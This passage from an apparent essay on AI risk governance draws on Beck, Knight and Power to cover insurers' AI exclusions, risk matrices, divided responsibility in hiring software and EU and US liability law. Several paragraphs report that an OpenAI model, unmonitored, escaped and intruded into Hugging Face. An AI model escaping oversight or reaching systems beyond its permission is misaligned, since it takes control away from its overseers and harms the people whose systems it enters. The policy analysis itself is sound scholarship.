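As a remedy, Power wanted organisations to have risk managers who could question the control system itself, and to place less blame on people who report problems. In politics, Power wanted "safe havens for judgement", in which the public accepts that a reasonable expert decision may turn out badly. An engineer at the hiring company could then write "I think this test misses most age bias" without fearing that it would end their career. Experts would remain accountable, and society would still have to deal with "outright rogues". Rowe supported the idea and wanted proportionate responses to honest errors.

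Power saw that no organisation has a good reason to go first, and Anthropic makes the same argument about pausing alone. It has nevertheless taken some small steps within its own policy. Staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These promises protect employees who criticise the company without excusing it from answering the criticism.

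Extending the same tolerance to developers themselves is more worrying. Power was defending professions such as medicine and accountancy, to which society grants a monopoly in return for making difficult judgements. AI developers have no such agreement with the public, and no professional body can strike off a careless developer. A company that asked for room to make honest mistakes might mainly want to avoid outside scrutiny.

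OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how difficult it would be to tell an honest mistake from a reckless one. According to Constantin, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Taken at face value, this is an expert admitting a misjudgement, the kind of candour that Power wanted to protect. But California's lawsuit alleges that the company acted knowingly. To decide between these accounts, a court would need records of what the staff believed before the model escaped, which are the records people who fear blame are least likely to write.

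## Incalculable risk and the limits of insurance

A company that fears a lawsuit can usually buy insurance against it. Because the insurer risks its own money, it has good reason to estimate how often the company's product causes harm and how much that harm costs. If no insurer will quote a price, the reason may be that nobody can make those estimates. Ulrich Beck built part of his theory of the risk society on this possibility. If he was right and the worst dangers of AI are uninsurable for this reason, a developer's figures for them are closer to guesses than to calculations, however carefully its staff fill in the risk register.

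### How hazards outgrew insurance

In the early factories, employers could say that a worker who lost an arm had been careless. Insurance made it possible to compensate workers without settling who was at fault. Nobody can predict which worker will have an accident, but the number of accidents among thousands of workers is fairly regular. An insurer can therefore estimate next year's total, collect enough in premiums and pay the injured. In a conversation published in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner et al., 2011), Beck called insurance "the key answer" to the uncertainties of modernisation. He drew on François Ewald's work on insurance as a technique of government.

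Insurance works if accidents are common enough to calculate, money can compensate for the loss, and the insurer can spread the cost over many people. Beck argued that industrial society went on to produce hazards that met none of these conditions. His main example in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society* (1986), was nuclear power. A reactor accident can harm people far away or born years later. He wrote that nuclear plants were "not privately insured or insurable" and that the established way of calculating risk "collapses" when experts apply it to them.

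Chemists developed CFCs around 1929, and they worked well as coolants. Rowland and Molina did not hypothesize until 1974 that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck, 2006) uses the case to show that the most serious danger can be one that nobody has thought of. No insurer could have priced the damage for about 45 years because no one knew about it.

Beck calls such hazards manufactured uncertainties. In his 2008 lecture *World at Risk*, he defined them as new risks that are unintended side effects of technological and economic development. More research does not necessarily remove them, since research also produces new technologies with their own side effects. He listed three features of global risks of this kind: their causes and effects are not confined to one place, their consequences are incalculable, and no payment can compensate for them.

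By then Beck had also softened the claim. In 1986 he had written that risk assessment and insurance had "collapsed", but now he described them as "no longer fully functional". In *Individualization revisited*, a mostly sympathetic article, Burgess (2017) explains that Beck was more concerned with provoking other sociologists than with consistency. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is still enough to call a risk register into question. Beck's sharpest remark about such documents, an early form of the substitution claim, was that treating the new hazards as normal risks is a false but "very effective way of legitimizing them".

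### A known failure rate and an unknown one

Beck relied on a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat them as an ordinary cost of production. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937 when he wrote "We simply do not know" about the price of copper twenty years ahead, for which there was no basis for calculating any probability.

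Wrongful rejections by hiring software can be treated like burst bottles. Suppose the software handles 100,000 applications a year and wrongly rejects one applicant in every thousand, and each mistake costs the vendor $500 to settle. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, added up over all the cases. Here it is 100,000 × 0.001 × $500, or $50,000 a year. If the mistakes are independent, the vendor will make between about 80 and 120 of them in 95 years out of 100. It can budget for losses in that range, and an insurer could sell it a policy.

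Now suppose an advanced model could cause a catastrophe costing $10 billion, and its developer puts the chance at one in a million each year. The expected loss is only $10,000, a fifth of the loss from the hiring software. But the developer has never seen such a catastrophe, so its estimate comes from a chain of assumptions. If the estimate is a thousand times too low, the expected loss is $10 million.

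Experience will not settle the matter soon. Even if the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, the developer has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. The developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below one in a thousand, and the model would have to stay the same throughout.

Many companies enter such estimates in a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. They typically score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. For example, a likelihood of 1 might mean "less than once in a hundred years" and 5 "every year", while a severity of 1 might mean "under $10,000 per incident" and 5 "over $10 million".

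| Danger | How often | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss | Score in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | About 100 a year | $500 | $50,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Catastrophe, if the estimate is right | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | $10 billion | $10,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Catastrophe, if the estimate is a thousand times too low | 1 in 1,000 a year | $10 billion | $10 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |

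All three rows get the same score and probably the same reassuring colour. The lowest likelihood band is wide enough to contain both estimates of the catastrophe's likelihood, so a thousandfold error doesn't change the score. The top severity band has no upper limit, so a loss of $10 billion counts the same as one of $11 million. The matrix also doesn't show that the first row is based on records and the other two on assumptions.

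People can put a probability on their own doubt, so a statistician could object that Knight's line is too sharp. Suppose the developer is 99% sure of its estimate and gives a 1% chance to the figure that is a thousand times higher. The combined probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. This calculation is useful because it shows that a small doubt about the method can add ten times as much to the total as the estimate itself. But the result depends almost entirely on the 1%, and the developer has no records for estimating that either.

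Even in the well-measured row, the expected loss does not show how the harm is distributed. Beck mocked a German expert council for reporting that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". If two men have two apples and one eats both, he wrote, they have eaten one each on average. An expected loss of $50,000 is the same whether the hundred wrongly rejected applicants are a cross-section of the public or are all over 55.

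### Private insurance as a boundary

Beck proposed using the limits of insurance to tell when a society had moved from calculable hazards to incalculable ones. *Climate change and insurance* (Collier, Elliott and Lehtonen, 2021) summarises his idea as the claim that the limits of insurance cover marked the boundaries of the risk society. The test is attractive because insurers have no political reason to exaggerate a danger. If a company's engineers call a technology safe but no insurer will cover it, the refusal gives the public information that the engineers' report did not contain.

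Nuclear power, Beck's own example, is a problem for the test. Private insurers in the United States had covered nuclear plants since the 1950s, though only up to a fixed sum and under a law that also limited operators' liability. Beck's later claim in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* that the new threats are "no longer insurable in their ultimate effects" is easier to defend, because it allows for policies that cover losses up to a limit.

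Terrorism was a harder test of insurance. In a 2005 article for the Cato Institute, Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, who study risk at the University of Pennsylvania, examine the American insurance market before and after 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them an estimated $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event. In October 2001 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for the industry, asked every state for permission to exclude terrorism, and 45 states had agreed by early 2002.

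The price of the remaining cover shows how uncertain insurers had become. Before the attacks, O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year, so each dollar of cover cost about 276 times as much. The danger to the airport had surely not grown that much. Insurers may have been undercharging before, but Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan also cite pre-2001 studies in which insurance professionals recommended considerably higher premiums when probabilities or losses were ambiguous. Some firms paid $900,000 for $9 million of cover, a fair price only if they expected an attack about once in ten years.

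At the end of 2002, Congress required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised that the government would pay 90% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to an industry total of $100 billion. Prices halved between early 2003 and 2004, and more firms bought policies.

Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, treat this episode as evidence against Beck. They found that the system compensated the losses of 2001 reasonably well and that insurers and government kept cover available in many contexts. Burgess likewise calls the claim that such risks are uninsurable factually weak, since even earthquakes in Japan and a repeat of 11 September have proved insurable with the state as insurer of last resort.

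That last condition considerably weakens the critics' objection, because Beck's test concerned private insurance. He replied to them in 2009 that private cover for catastrophes does exist but is "selective" and "fragile", and that insurers had resumed covering terrorism only once the state backed them. Later events support him on this point. Congress set up the American scheme for three years, and in 2019 extended it to the end of 2027. Ericson and Doyle also found the system fragile, and noted that insurers' own decisions can create shortages of cover.

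A stronger objection to the test is that old hazards can be uninsurable too. Fackler, in a paper for actuaries, notes that war damage is generally uninsurable because nobody can calculate its scope or probability. War is much older than industrial society, so a lack of insurance cannot by itself show that a hazard is new or that modern technology produced it. It shows at most that insurers don't expect to make money from covering the hazard on any terms that customers would accept.

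### Insurers' response to AI

The Insurance Services Office, now part of the data company Verisk, has also written exclusions for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add its standard clauses on generative AI to general liability policies, which cover a business that injures a customer or damages someone's property. The broadest clause removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for harms such as defamation.

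Some insurers have drafted their own AI exclusions. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. Berkley's clause, written for policies covering directors and professional firms, applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. Under this wording, an accountant who used a chatbot to draft a letter might lose cover for a claim about that letter. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusions. All these clauses are optional, so they do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

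Insurers gave reasons close to Beck's. One underwriter told the newspaper that AI models were too much of a black box. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, said that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. An insurer that covers a thousand shops against fire assumes that they will not all burn down on the same day. If all the shops use the same model to advise customers, a faulty update could produce a thousand claims in an afternoon.

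Developers of the largest models have the most trouble finding insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, although one source told the newspaper the figure was much lower. California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage, which is over three times even the higher figure.

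Other insurers have started to cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy underwritten at Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the start, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a certification standard called AIUC-1 and audits against it. This growing market fits Beck's claim that risks are "big business" for those who profit from them.

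These policies mostly cover the kind of failure in the first row of the table. An insurer can measure a chatbot's accuracy before it sells the policy and again when the customer makes a claim. So if private insurance has a boundary, it separates frequent, moderate AI errors from rare AI disasters. The broad exclusions also remove cover for small, common, measurable mistakes, which suggests that caution and a lack of records explain part of insurers' retreat.

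Insurance could also improve on the audits that Power criticised. An auditor collects the same fee whether or not the client's software later causes harm, but an insurer that certifies an unsafe product has to pay the claims, so it has a reason to examine more than the paperwork. But this incentive covers only harm that leads to a claim. An older applicant who never learns why the software rejected them will not sue, and so costs the insurer nothing. The insurer also has no money at stake in losses above the policy's limit.

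### Missing data or incalculable risk?

Most new products begin without a claims history. Fackler describes how an insurer that guesses its first premiums gradually collects enough claims to calculate them, until only minor uncertainty remains. On this view, AI in 2026 is at an early stage of this process, and Beck has mistaken a temporary shortage of data for a permanent feature of the hazard. The argument is strong for hiring tools and customer-service chatbots, which make enough mistakes for an insurer to learn from.

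Past claims are a weaker guide to risk where the product keeps changing. A fire insurer can use thirty years of records because buildings burn in much the same way as they did before. Claims against an AI model that developers have since replaced may be a poor guide to the risks of a successor that can carry out long tasks by itself. For the kind of rare catastrophe that worried Beck, insurers would have no useful data until one occurred.

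Insurers sometimes cover events for which they have few records. They combine scientific models with limits on how much they will pay, and pass on part of the loss. *Catastrophe risk* (Bougen, 2003) places these methods where worries about uninsurable disasters meet "the extremes of capitalist ingenuity". One method is the catastrophe bond, which pays investors a high rate of interest but costs them some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. By 2005, investors had bought only two bonds connected with terrorism, and both also covered other kinds of disaster. Storm modellers can use physics and long weather records, but terrorism is harder to model because terrorists can change targets in response to a new defence. Criminals who misuse AI can adapt in the same way.

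Capability tests can reduce the uncertainty even when no accident has occurred. If experts repeatedly fail to get a model to help with a weapon, the range of plausible losses shrinks. But these tests do not measure how often criminals will try to use the model, and developers can misjudge even its capabilities, as OpenAI said it had before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

Forecasters can at least put numbers on what remains. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion barely reduced the gap. This eightfold disagreement is far smaller than the thousandfold error in the table, so such forecasts are better than nothing. But nobody has a track record of predicting extinction,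 and both groups could be badly wrong.

Insurance also depends on more than calculation. According to Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan, an insurer must be able to estimate the chance and size of a loss and set a premium for each class of customer, and it may still decline to offer cover if it sees no profit. Even if the probability of extinction were known exactly, there would be no market for insurance against it, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Beck's claim that disasters of that size cannot be compensated therefore holds even if he is wrong that their risk cannot be calculated. He took from Ewald the conclusion that prevention has to come first.

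### Risk in connected systems

Sociologists have extended Beck's theory to digital technology by looking at how systems depend on one another. Dean Curran compares digital networks to the banks whose links spread losses in the financial crisis. Technology companies profit from collecting data and connecting more devices and services, but each new connection gives a fault or an attacker another route. Much of the resulting harm falls on people who had no say in making the connection. Curran's account supports Beck on manufactured uncertainty, because the danger comes from the same connections that make the services useful.

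Terrorism insurers had already faced this problem. No firm in the World Trade Center could have protected itself against a security failure at Boston's airport, so an insurer had little reason to offer it a discount for improving its own security. A careful business that depends on someone else's AI model is in a similar position.

In *Risk Society and AI*, a 2025 position paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the University of Oslo, Følstad and Brandtzaeg apply Beck's ideas to AI. They see three similarities between AI and the hazards he described: the effects are global, the dangers are diffuse and hard to predict, and it is difficult to identify who is responsible and who is harmed. Beck mentioned AI in his 2006 lecture, although they write that he did not discuss it. He named it, along with genetic engineering and communications technology, as something that could weaken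 the state's monopoly on force. He gave it only a sentence, so the application to present-day AI is still largely theirs.

They mainly object that current methods judge one AI system at a time. Article 9 works this way, since each provider keeps its own file. They propose assessing AI across whole societies and sharing research questions, data and results openly, so that the public can see people studying the risks. The paper is short and argues by analogy, without testing whether such assessments would find anything that the separate files miss.

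Suppose a qualified older applicant applies for ten jobs, and the software at each employer wrongly rejects one such applicant in ten. If the ten systems err independently, the chance that all of them reject this applicant is one in ten billion. If they all run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in ten. Each vendor would record a 10% error rate in both cases. Someone would have to compare decisions about the same applicants across employers to tell the two cases apart, and Article 9 does not assign that task to any single vendor.

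## Organised irresponsibility: who answers when the procedure was followed

When no company has the task of looking for a harm, the people who suffer it may find that none has to answer for it. Ulrich Beck called this organised irresponsibility, in which many parties help cause a harm but nobody can hold any of them to account.

In a 2009 essay, Beck wrote that modern societies assign responsibilities but spread them across science, business and politics, so that those in charge of something go unpunished for the result. *Risk Society* (Beck, 1992) describes German parents whose small children had attacks of pseudo-croup, a cough that left them gasping for air. Investigations had found that children often fell ill when the air contained 200 micrograms of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre. German rules allowed 400, four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable. The parents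 also discovered that officials averaged readings from heavily polluted districts with readings from wooded ones, which kept the average within the legal limit. In such a system, Beck wrote, "everyone has his own small responsibility", and each person can fulfil it without preventing the children's illness.

The phrase "organised irresponsibility" is older than Beck's use of it. Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, traces it to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who wrote in 1951 that people in earlier societies could see who had power over them, while people in modern ones face remote organisations and cannot tell whom to resist. Beck connected the idea to the law, where courts struggle to punish a harm they cannot trace to a single person or organisation.

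Beck used another term, relations of definition, to explain how such arrangements survive. These are the rules and institutions that settle what counts as a risk, who must prove it and what counts as proof. He modelled the term on Karl Marx's "relations of production", arguing that control over definitions gives some people power over those exposed to a danger, much as Marx thought owning the factories gave capitalists power over workers. In a 2008 lecture, Beck listed questions that reveal these relations, including who decides how hazardous a product is, who can demand information from whom, and who decides on compensation. In the German case, the rules that mattered most were the legal limit and the practice of averaging.

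In *Ulrich Beck*, Mythen (2004) calls the term "notoriously slippery" and treats it mainly as a name for institutions such as government, science, law and the media. Beck's definition also included the principles those institutions apply. Both parts matter for AI, where the term covers standards committees and the standards they write.

### Many hands and moral crumple zones

In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, later extended the problem to software, which many people and firms build together. A patient investigator can often reduce this difficulty by establishing who did what, but organised irresponsibility can remain even when all the facts are known.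 Everyone may know how much sulphur dioxide each factory emitted, and still no owner may be legally liable because every factory kept within its limit.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described cases in which someone does take the blame when an automated system fails, but it is a human operator who had little control. She compared these operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the operators protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

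In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case fits Elish's idea only in part, because the driver had stopped watching the road. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a machine did nearly all the driving.

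The aftermath also separates three meanings of responsibility: having the task of preventing a harm, having to explain it, and having to pay or accept punishment for it. Vasquez had the task of watching the road. Uber had to explain its safety arrangements to the investigators, and it paid a settlement to Herzberg's family. Only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. A critic who says that "nobody was responsible" for a harm may mean it in just one of these senses. Galantino adds a condition called attributability, which is that someone must be able to trace the harm to whoever caused it before anyone can be made to explain it, pay or accept punishment.

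### One rejected applicant, five files

Suppose an employer in the EU uses software to screen applicants for office jobs in 2028, when Article 9 of the EU AI Act should apply to hiring software. Applicants type answers to timed questions. The software sends each answer, and the time it took, to another company's large general-purpose model, which returns a score. Applicants who dictate their answers or use a screen reader take longer, and the model scores them lower because it treats the extra time as hesitation.

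In one year the employer receives 1,000 applications, 50 of them from disabled people who use such tools. The software shortlists 380 of the other 950 applicants (40%) but only 8 of the 50 (16%). Assume the two groups are equally qualified. One of the 42 rejected disabled applicants complains, and each organisation involved opens its files.

| Party | Document it holds | What it can truthfully say |
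|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Technical documentation for companies that build on the model | "We told the vendor that we had not tested the model for ranking job applicants." |
| Software vendor | Risk management file, with test results by age, sex and ethnic origin | "We tested every group for which we had data, and we told employers to offer disabled applicants another way to apply." |
| Auditor | Certificate for the vendor's management system | "The vendor hired us to check its system for managing risk, and the system worked as described." |
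| Standards body | Published standard on risk management | "We tell firms to identify the groups at risk. We do not inspect products." |
| Employer | The vendor's declaration of conformity, the certificate, and a log of human approvals | "We bought a certified product, followed the instructions, and had a recruiter confirm every rejection." |

All five statements can be true together, although each party could have prevented the harm. The vendor could have paid disabled people to try the software. The auditor could have asked which groups were missing from the test results. The employer offered another way to apply but put the link at the bottom of a page that few applicants read.

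The example involves all three problems to some degree. Dividing the fault among the five is a problem of many hands. If the law accepts all five defences, the result is organised irresponsibility. The recruiter who confirmed the 612 rejections is the most likely moral crumple zone. Checking them would have taken more than ten hours even at one minute each, and nothing on the screen showed that an applicant had used dictation software. The employer could still discipline the recruiter for careless checking and keep using the hiring software.

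The applicant would also have trouble proving that the fault cost them their place. If the software had treated everyone alike, it would have shortlisted 20 of the 50 disabled applicants instead of 8, so 12 of the 42 rejected applicants lost a place because of the fault. The other 30 would have been rejected anyway. A rejected applicant who knows only these totals can show a 12 in 42 chance, about 29%, that the fault made the difference. If a court requires each person to prove that it more likely than not did, all 42 will lose, including the 12 who would otherwise have been shortlisted.

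Beck described the same problem in pollution cases. Many chimneys release the same gas, and the illnesses it causes have other possible causes, so a victim can almost never trace an illness to one factory. He argued that requiring strict proof of causation is good practice in a laboratory but leads officials to dismiss most such hazards. He contrasted Germany with Japan, where judges had accepted statistical correlations between pollution and disease as proof of causation and ordered companies to pay large sums.

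### What the documents are worth in law

The AI Act gives the vendor's documents some legal force. Under Article 40, the authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, unless someone proves otherwise. This presumption of conformity begins only when the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Its limits also help the applicant, because a standard on quality management creates no presumption that the software is free of bias, and conformity with the AI Act does not settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law.

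The employer's position under discrimination law is much weaker than its file suggests. An EU directive from 2000 bans discrimination at work on grounds including disability. It covers practices that put disabled people at a particular disadvantage, even unintentionally. Once the applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. It could try to show that the timed test was an appropriate and necessary way to choose office staff, but a certificate for the vendor's management system would hardly help it do so.

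The applicant will have difficulty obtaining the facts. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a court could take into account an employer's refusal to disclose anything. The AI Act improves on this a little. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union’s AI Act*, note that people subject to most high-risk systems can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. But an explanation of one rejection would not include the figures for the other 49 disabled applicants, which are the best evidence of discrimination.

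#### Claims against the vendor and the developer

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive covering fault-based claims for harm caused by AI systems. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. This could have helped the applicant sue the vendor. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves such claims to the differing laws of the member states.

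The new Product Liability Directive is stronger, but it covers different harms. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

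Suppose the faulty software controlled an insulin pump and injured a patient. The patient could then demand the manufacturer's risk file as evidence, and a gap in it might help to establish a defect. Following a harmonised standard would not be a complete defence, because the directive excuses a defect that results from obeying a legal requirement, and these standards are voluntary. But the directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. According to its recitals, discrimination alone does not create liability under it. The EU's most generous rules of evidence are therefore unlikely to help the rejected applicant.

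#### Compliance defences in the United States

Some American states have written risk management frameworks into the legal defences available to companies. Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it both substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI, or another recognised framework, and discovers its own violation through an internal review.

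The defence would rarely matter in a case like the applicant's, because the Texas law requires intent and unequal results alone do not prove it. A vendor that never thought about disabled applicants has not broken the law, so in such cases the narrow definition of the offence protects companies more than any document does. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

Colorado's 2024 AI law was broader. As first passed, it required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination, and presumed that they had done so if they followed the law's procedures. It also gave a defence to a company that found and fixed a violation while complying with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect and has since revised it, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how legislators can make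 compliance with a framework part of a legal defence than of what protects a company now.

Disabled applicants can still use federal law, whatever the states do. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* says that employers using Workday's software rejected him more than a hundred times, and he is suing the vendor for discrimination, including on grounds of disability. Workday denies the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that a vendor can act as the employers' agent. If courts adopt that theory, vendors will find it much harder to argue that only the employer made the decision.

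### The judgements that providers make for themselves

Smuha and Yeung argue that the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves its most important judgements to the companies it regulates, without adequate oversight. A software firm has to decide what counts as a risk to a fundamental right, how much remaining risk is acceptable, and what kind of risk management system satisfies Article 9. The firm usually assesses itself before sale, so public authorities react only later, if they have grounds for suspicion. Smuha and Yeung describe these authorities as "twice-removed" from most of the work of compliance.

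Smuha and Yeung argue that harmonised standards put these judgements even further out of the public's reach. Standards committees consist mainly of engineers and computer scientists, often from large companies, and campaign groups seldom have the money or technical staff to take part. An inspector can measure a chemical leak, but whether an employer has violated someone's rights depends on the circumstances and on how courts have interpreted the right. Smuha and Yeung doubt that a general standard with measurable tests can capture this. When an EU expert group piloted an earlier checklist for trustworthy AI, most respondents were mystified by the request to consider fundamental rights at all.

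They support their doubts about self-assessment with Larson and Jordan's study of toy recalls. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. The comparison is suggestive, but a high recall rate can also mean inspectors are good at finding dangerous toys.

Their other main example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received them, and possibly ten times as many worldwide. A German certifier had approved PIP's quality management system, but the procedure PIP had chosen did not require the certifier to inspect the implants.

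The legal aftermath lasted more than ten years and is a good test of whether such a certificate protects anyone. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, but the company had collapsed and could not compensate its victims, many of whom sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, even though following the procedure had given it a serious defence.

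Smuha and Yeung argue from the design of the Act, since no company has yet had to comply with Article 9. They show that a careless provider could pass its own assessment without anyone noticing for some time, but they cannot show how many providers will do so. A provider that misjudges a vague requirement also still risks a large fine.

### Testing the responsibility claim

Critics argue that documented risk processes move responsibility from people onto procedure because the work is divided among organisations, each with a limited duty, and no duty covers the result. This describes the model developer, the auditor and the standards body in the hiring example fairly well, but not the employer. Under discrimination law, the employer is answerable for the effect of its hiring practices, whoever built the software.

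The claim also assumes that each organisation followed its procedure. The example was built that way, but in real disasters someone has usually departed from the procedure. The Nimrod project team broke its own safety plan, and its independent adviser approved reports it had not read. In such cases, an investigator can use the procedure to show what people did wrong. Many organisations do not handle their paperwork competently enough for organised irresponsibility to occur in its pure form.

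Next, the people who judge the case have to accept the documents as an answer. Laws differ so much on this point that no general claim can be right, and critics make a stronger case when they name the law they mean. A harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof under the AI Act, a certificate does very little under EU discrimination law, and a manufacturer's own file can help an injured patient sue the manufacturer.

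The claim is most convincing when it describes the injured person's position. A rejected applicant may not know that software made the decision, that 41 other disabled applicants also failed, or which company trained the model. Even a favourable burden of proof is useless to someone who never learns they have a case. But secrecy and expense cause much of this trouble, and would do so even if the companies kept no risk files.

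Critics who say that responsibility has moved must also show where it was before. Twenty years ago, a manager who disliked hiring disabled people could throw their applications away and leave no record. That manager was morally responsible but almost never had to explain the decision or face consequences. The situation has changed partly because five organisations now take part in a decision that one used to make. Buying in software and models would divide responsibility even if no law required anyone to document a risk. The responsibility claim is weakest on this point, because the documents did not create the division, although they may make it look orderly.

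#### How documents create responsibility

Defenders of risk management can argue that documents create responsibility where there was none. A risk register names an owner for each risk. Test results and logs give claimants evidence, and a published promise gives a regulator something to enforce, as under California's SB 53. Haddon-Cave could name and criticise ten individuals because the Nimrod safety case had left a paper trail.

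This reply refutes the view that procedure always removes responsibility, but it is less convincing for the three kinds of responsibility together. Naming a risk owner assigns a task, but the owner may be a junior employee with no power to delay a launch. That employee could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Evidence helps only those who can obtain it. The vendor in the example never promised to test its software with disabled people, so no regulator could fine it for breaking that promise.

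Holding a named person to account can also leave the larger cause in place. Galantino discusses the 2007 fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin, which killed seven workers. The trial exposed serious individual failings, but Galantino warns that singling out dangerous individuals excuses everyone else who contributed and preserves the myth that an organisation can control every technical and human factor. The warning is reasonable, but it makes Beck's theory harder to test. If acquittals are read as evidence that nobody is responsible and convictions as evidence of scapegoating, no verdict could count against the theory. A fair test would also consider whether the firm changed its practices and whether victims received compensation.

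Mythen objects more broadly that Beck puts every attempt by institutions to manage environmental risk into "a single box marked 'obfuscation'", although these attempts have varied greatly in honesty and success between countries and periods. Laws on AI vary in the same way, and some make a company's documents more useful to its victims than to the company.

### The Minab school strike

Military targeting can involve even more parties than hiring, and secrecy keeps outsiders from tracing what each one did. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and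 over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so these remain allegations.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

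Both companies' statements may be true, and they resemble the defences in the hiring example. Amodei's answer also shows the difference between having a task and being able to explain what happened. A supplier that does not know what its model did in an operation cannot account for it, however good its safety documents are. Having a human involved does not settle who should answer either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that does not show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people would have worked at once and planners may have chosen targets long before. If the person who approved the strike had only a moment and an out-of-date picture, blaming that person alone would be a clear case of Elish's crumple zone.

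The case cannot yet support any of the three theories. An inquiry would have to establish who supplied the old information, who received the warnings, what Maven displayed and who approved the strike. If it answered those questions and nobody faced consequences, Beck's term would fit. If honest investigators could not separate the contributions, it would be a problem of many hands. The responsibility claim depends most on whether the people involved followed the required procedure, which is also unknown. The AI Act would not have applied, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

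### Shifting the burden of proof

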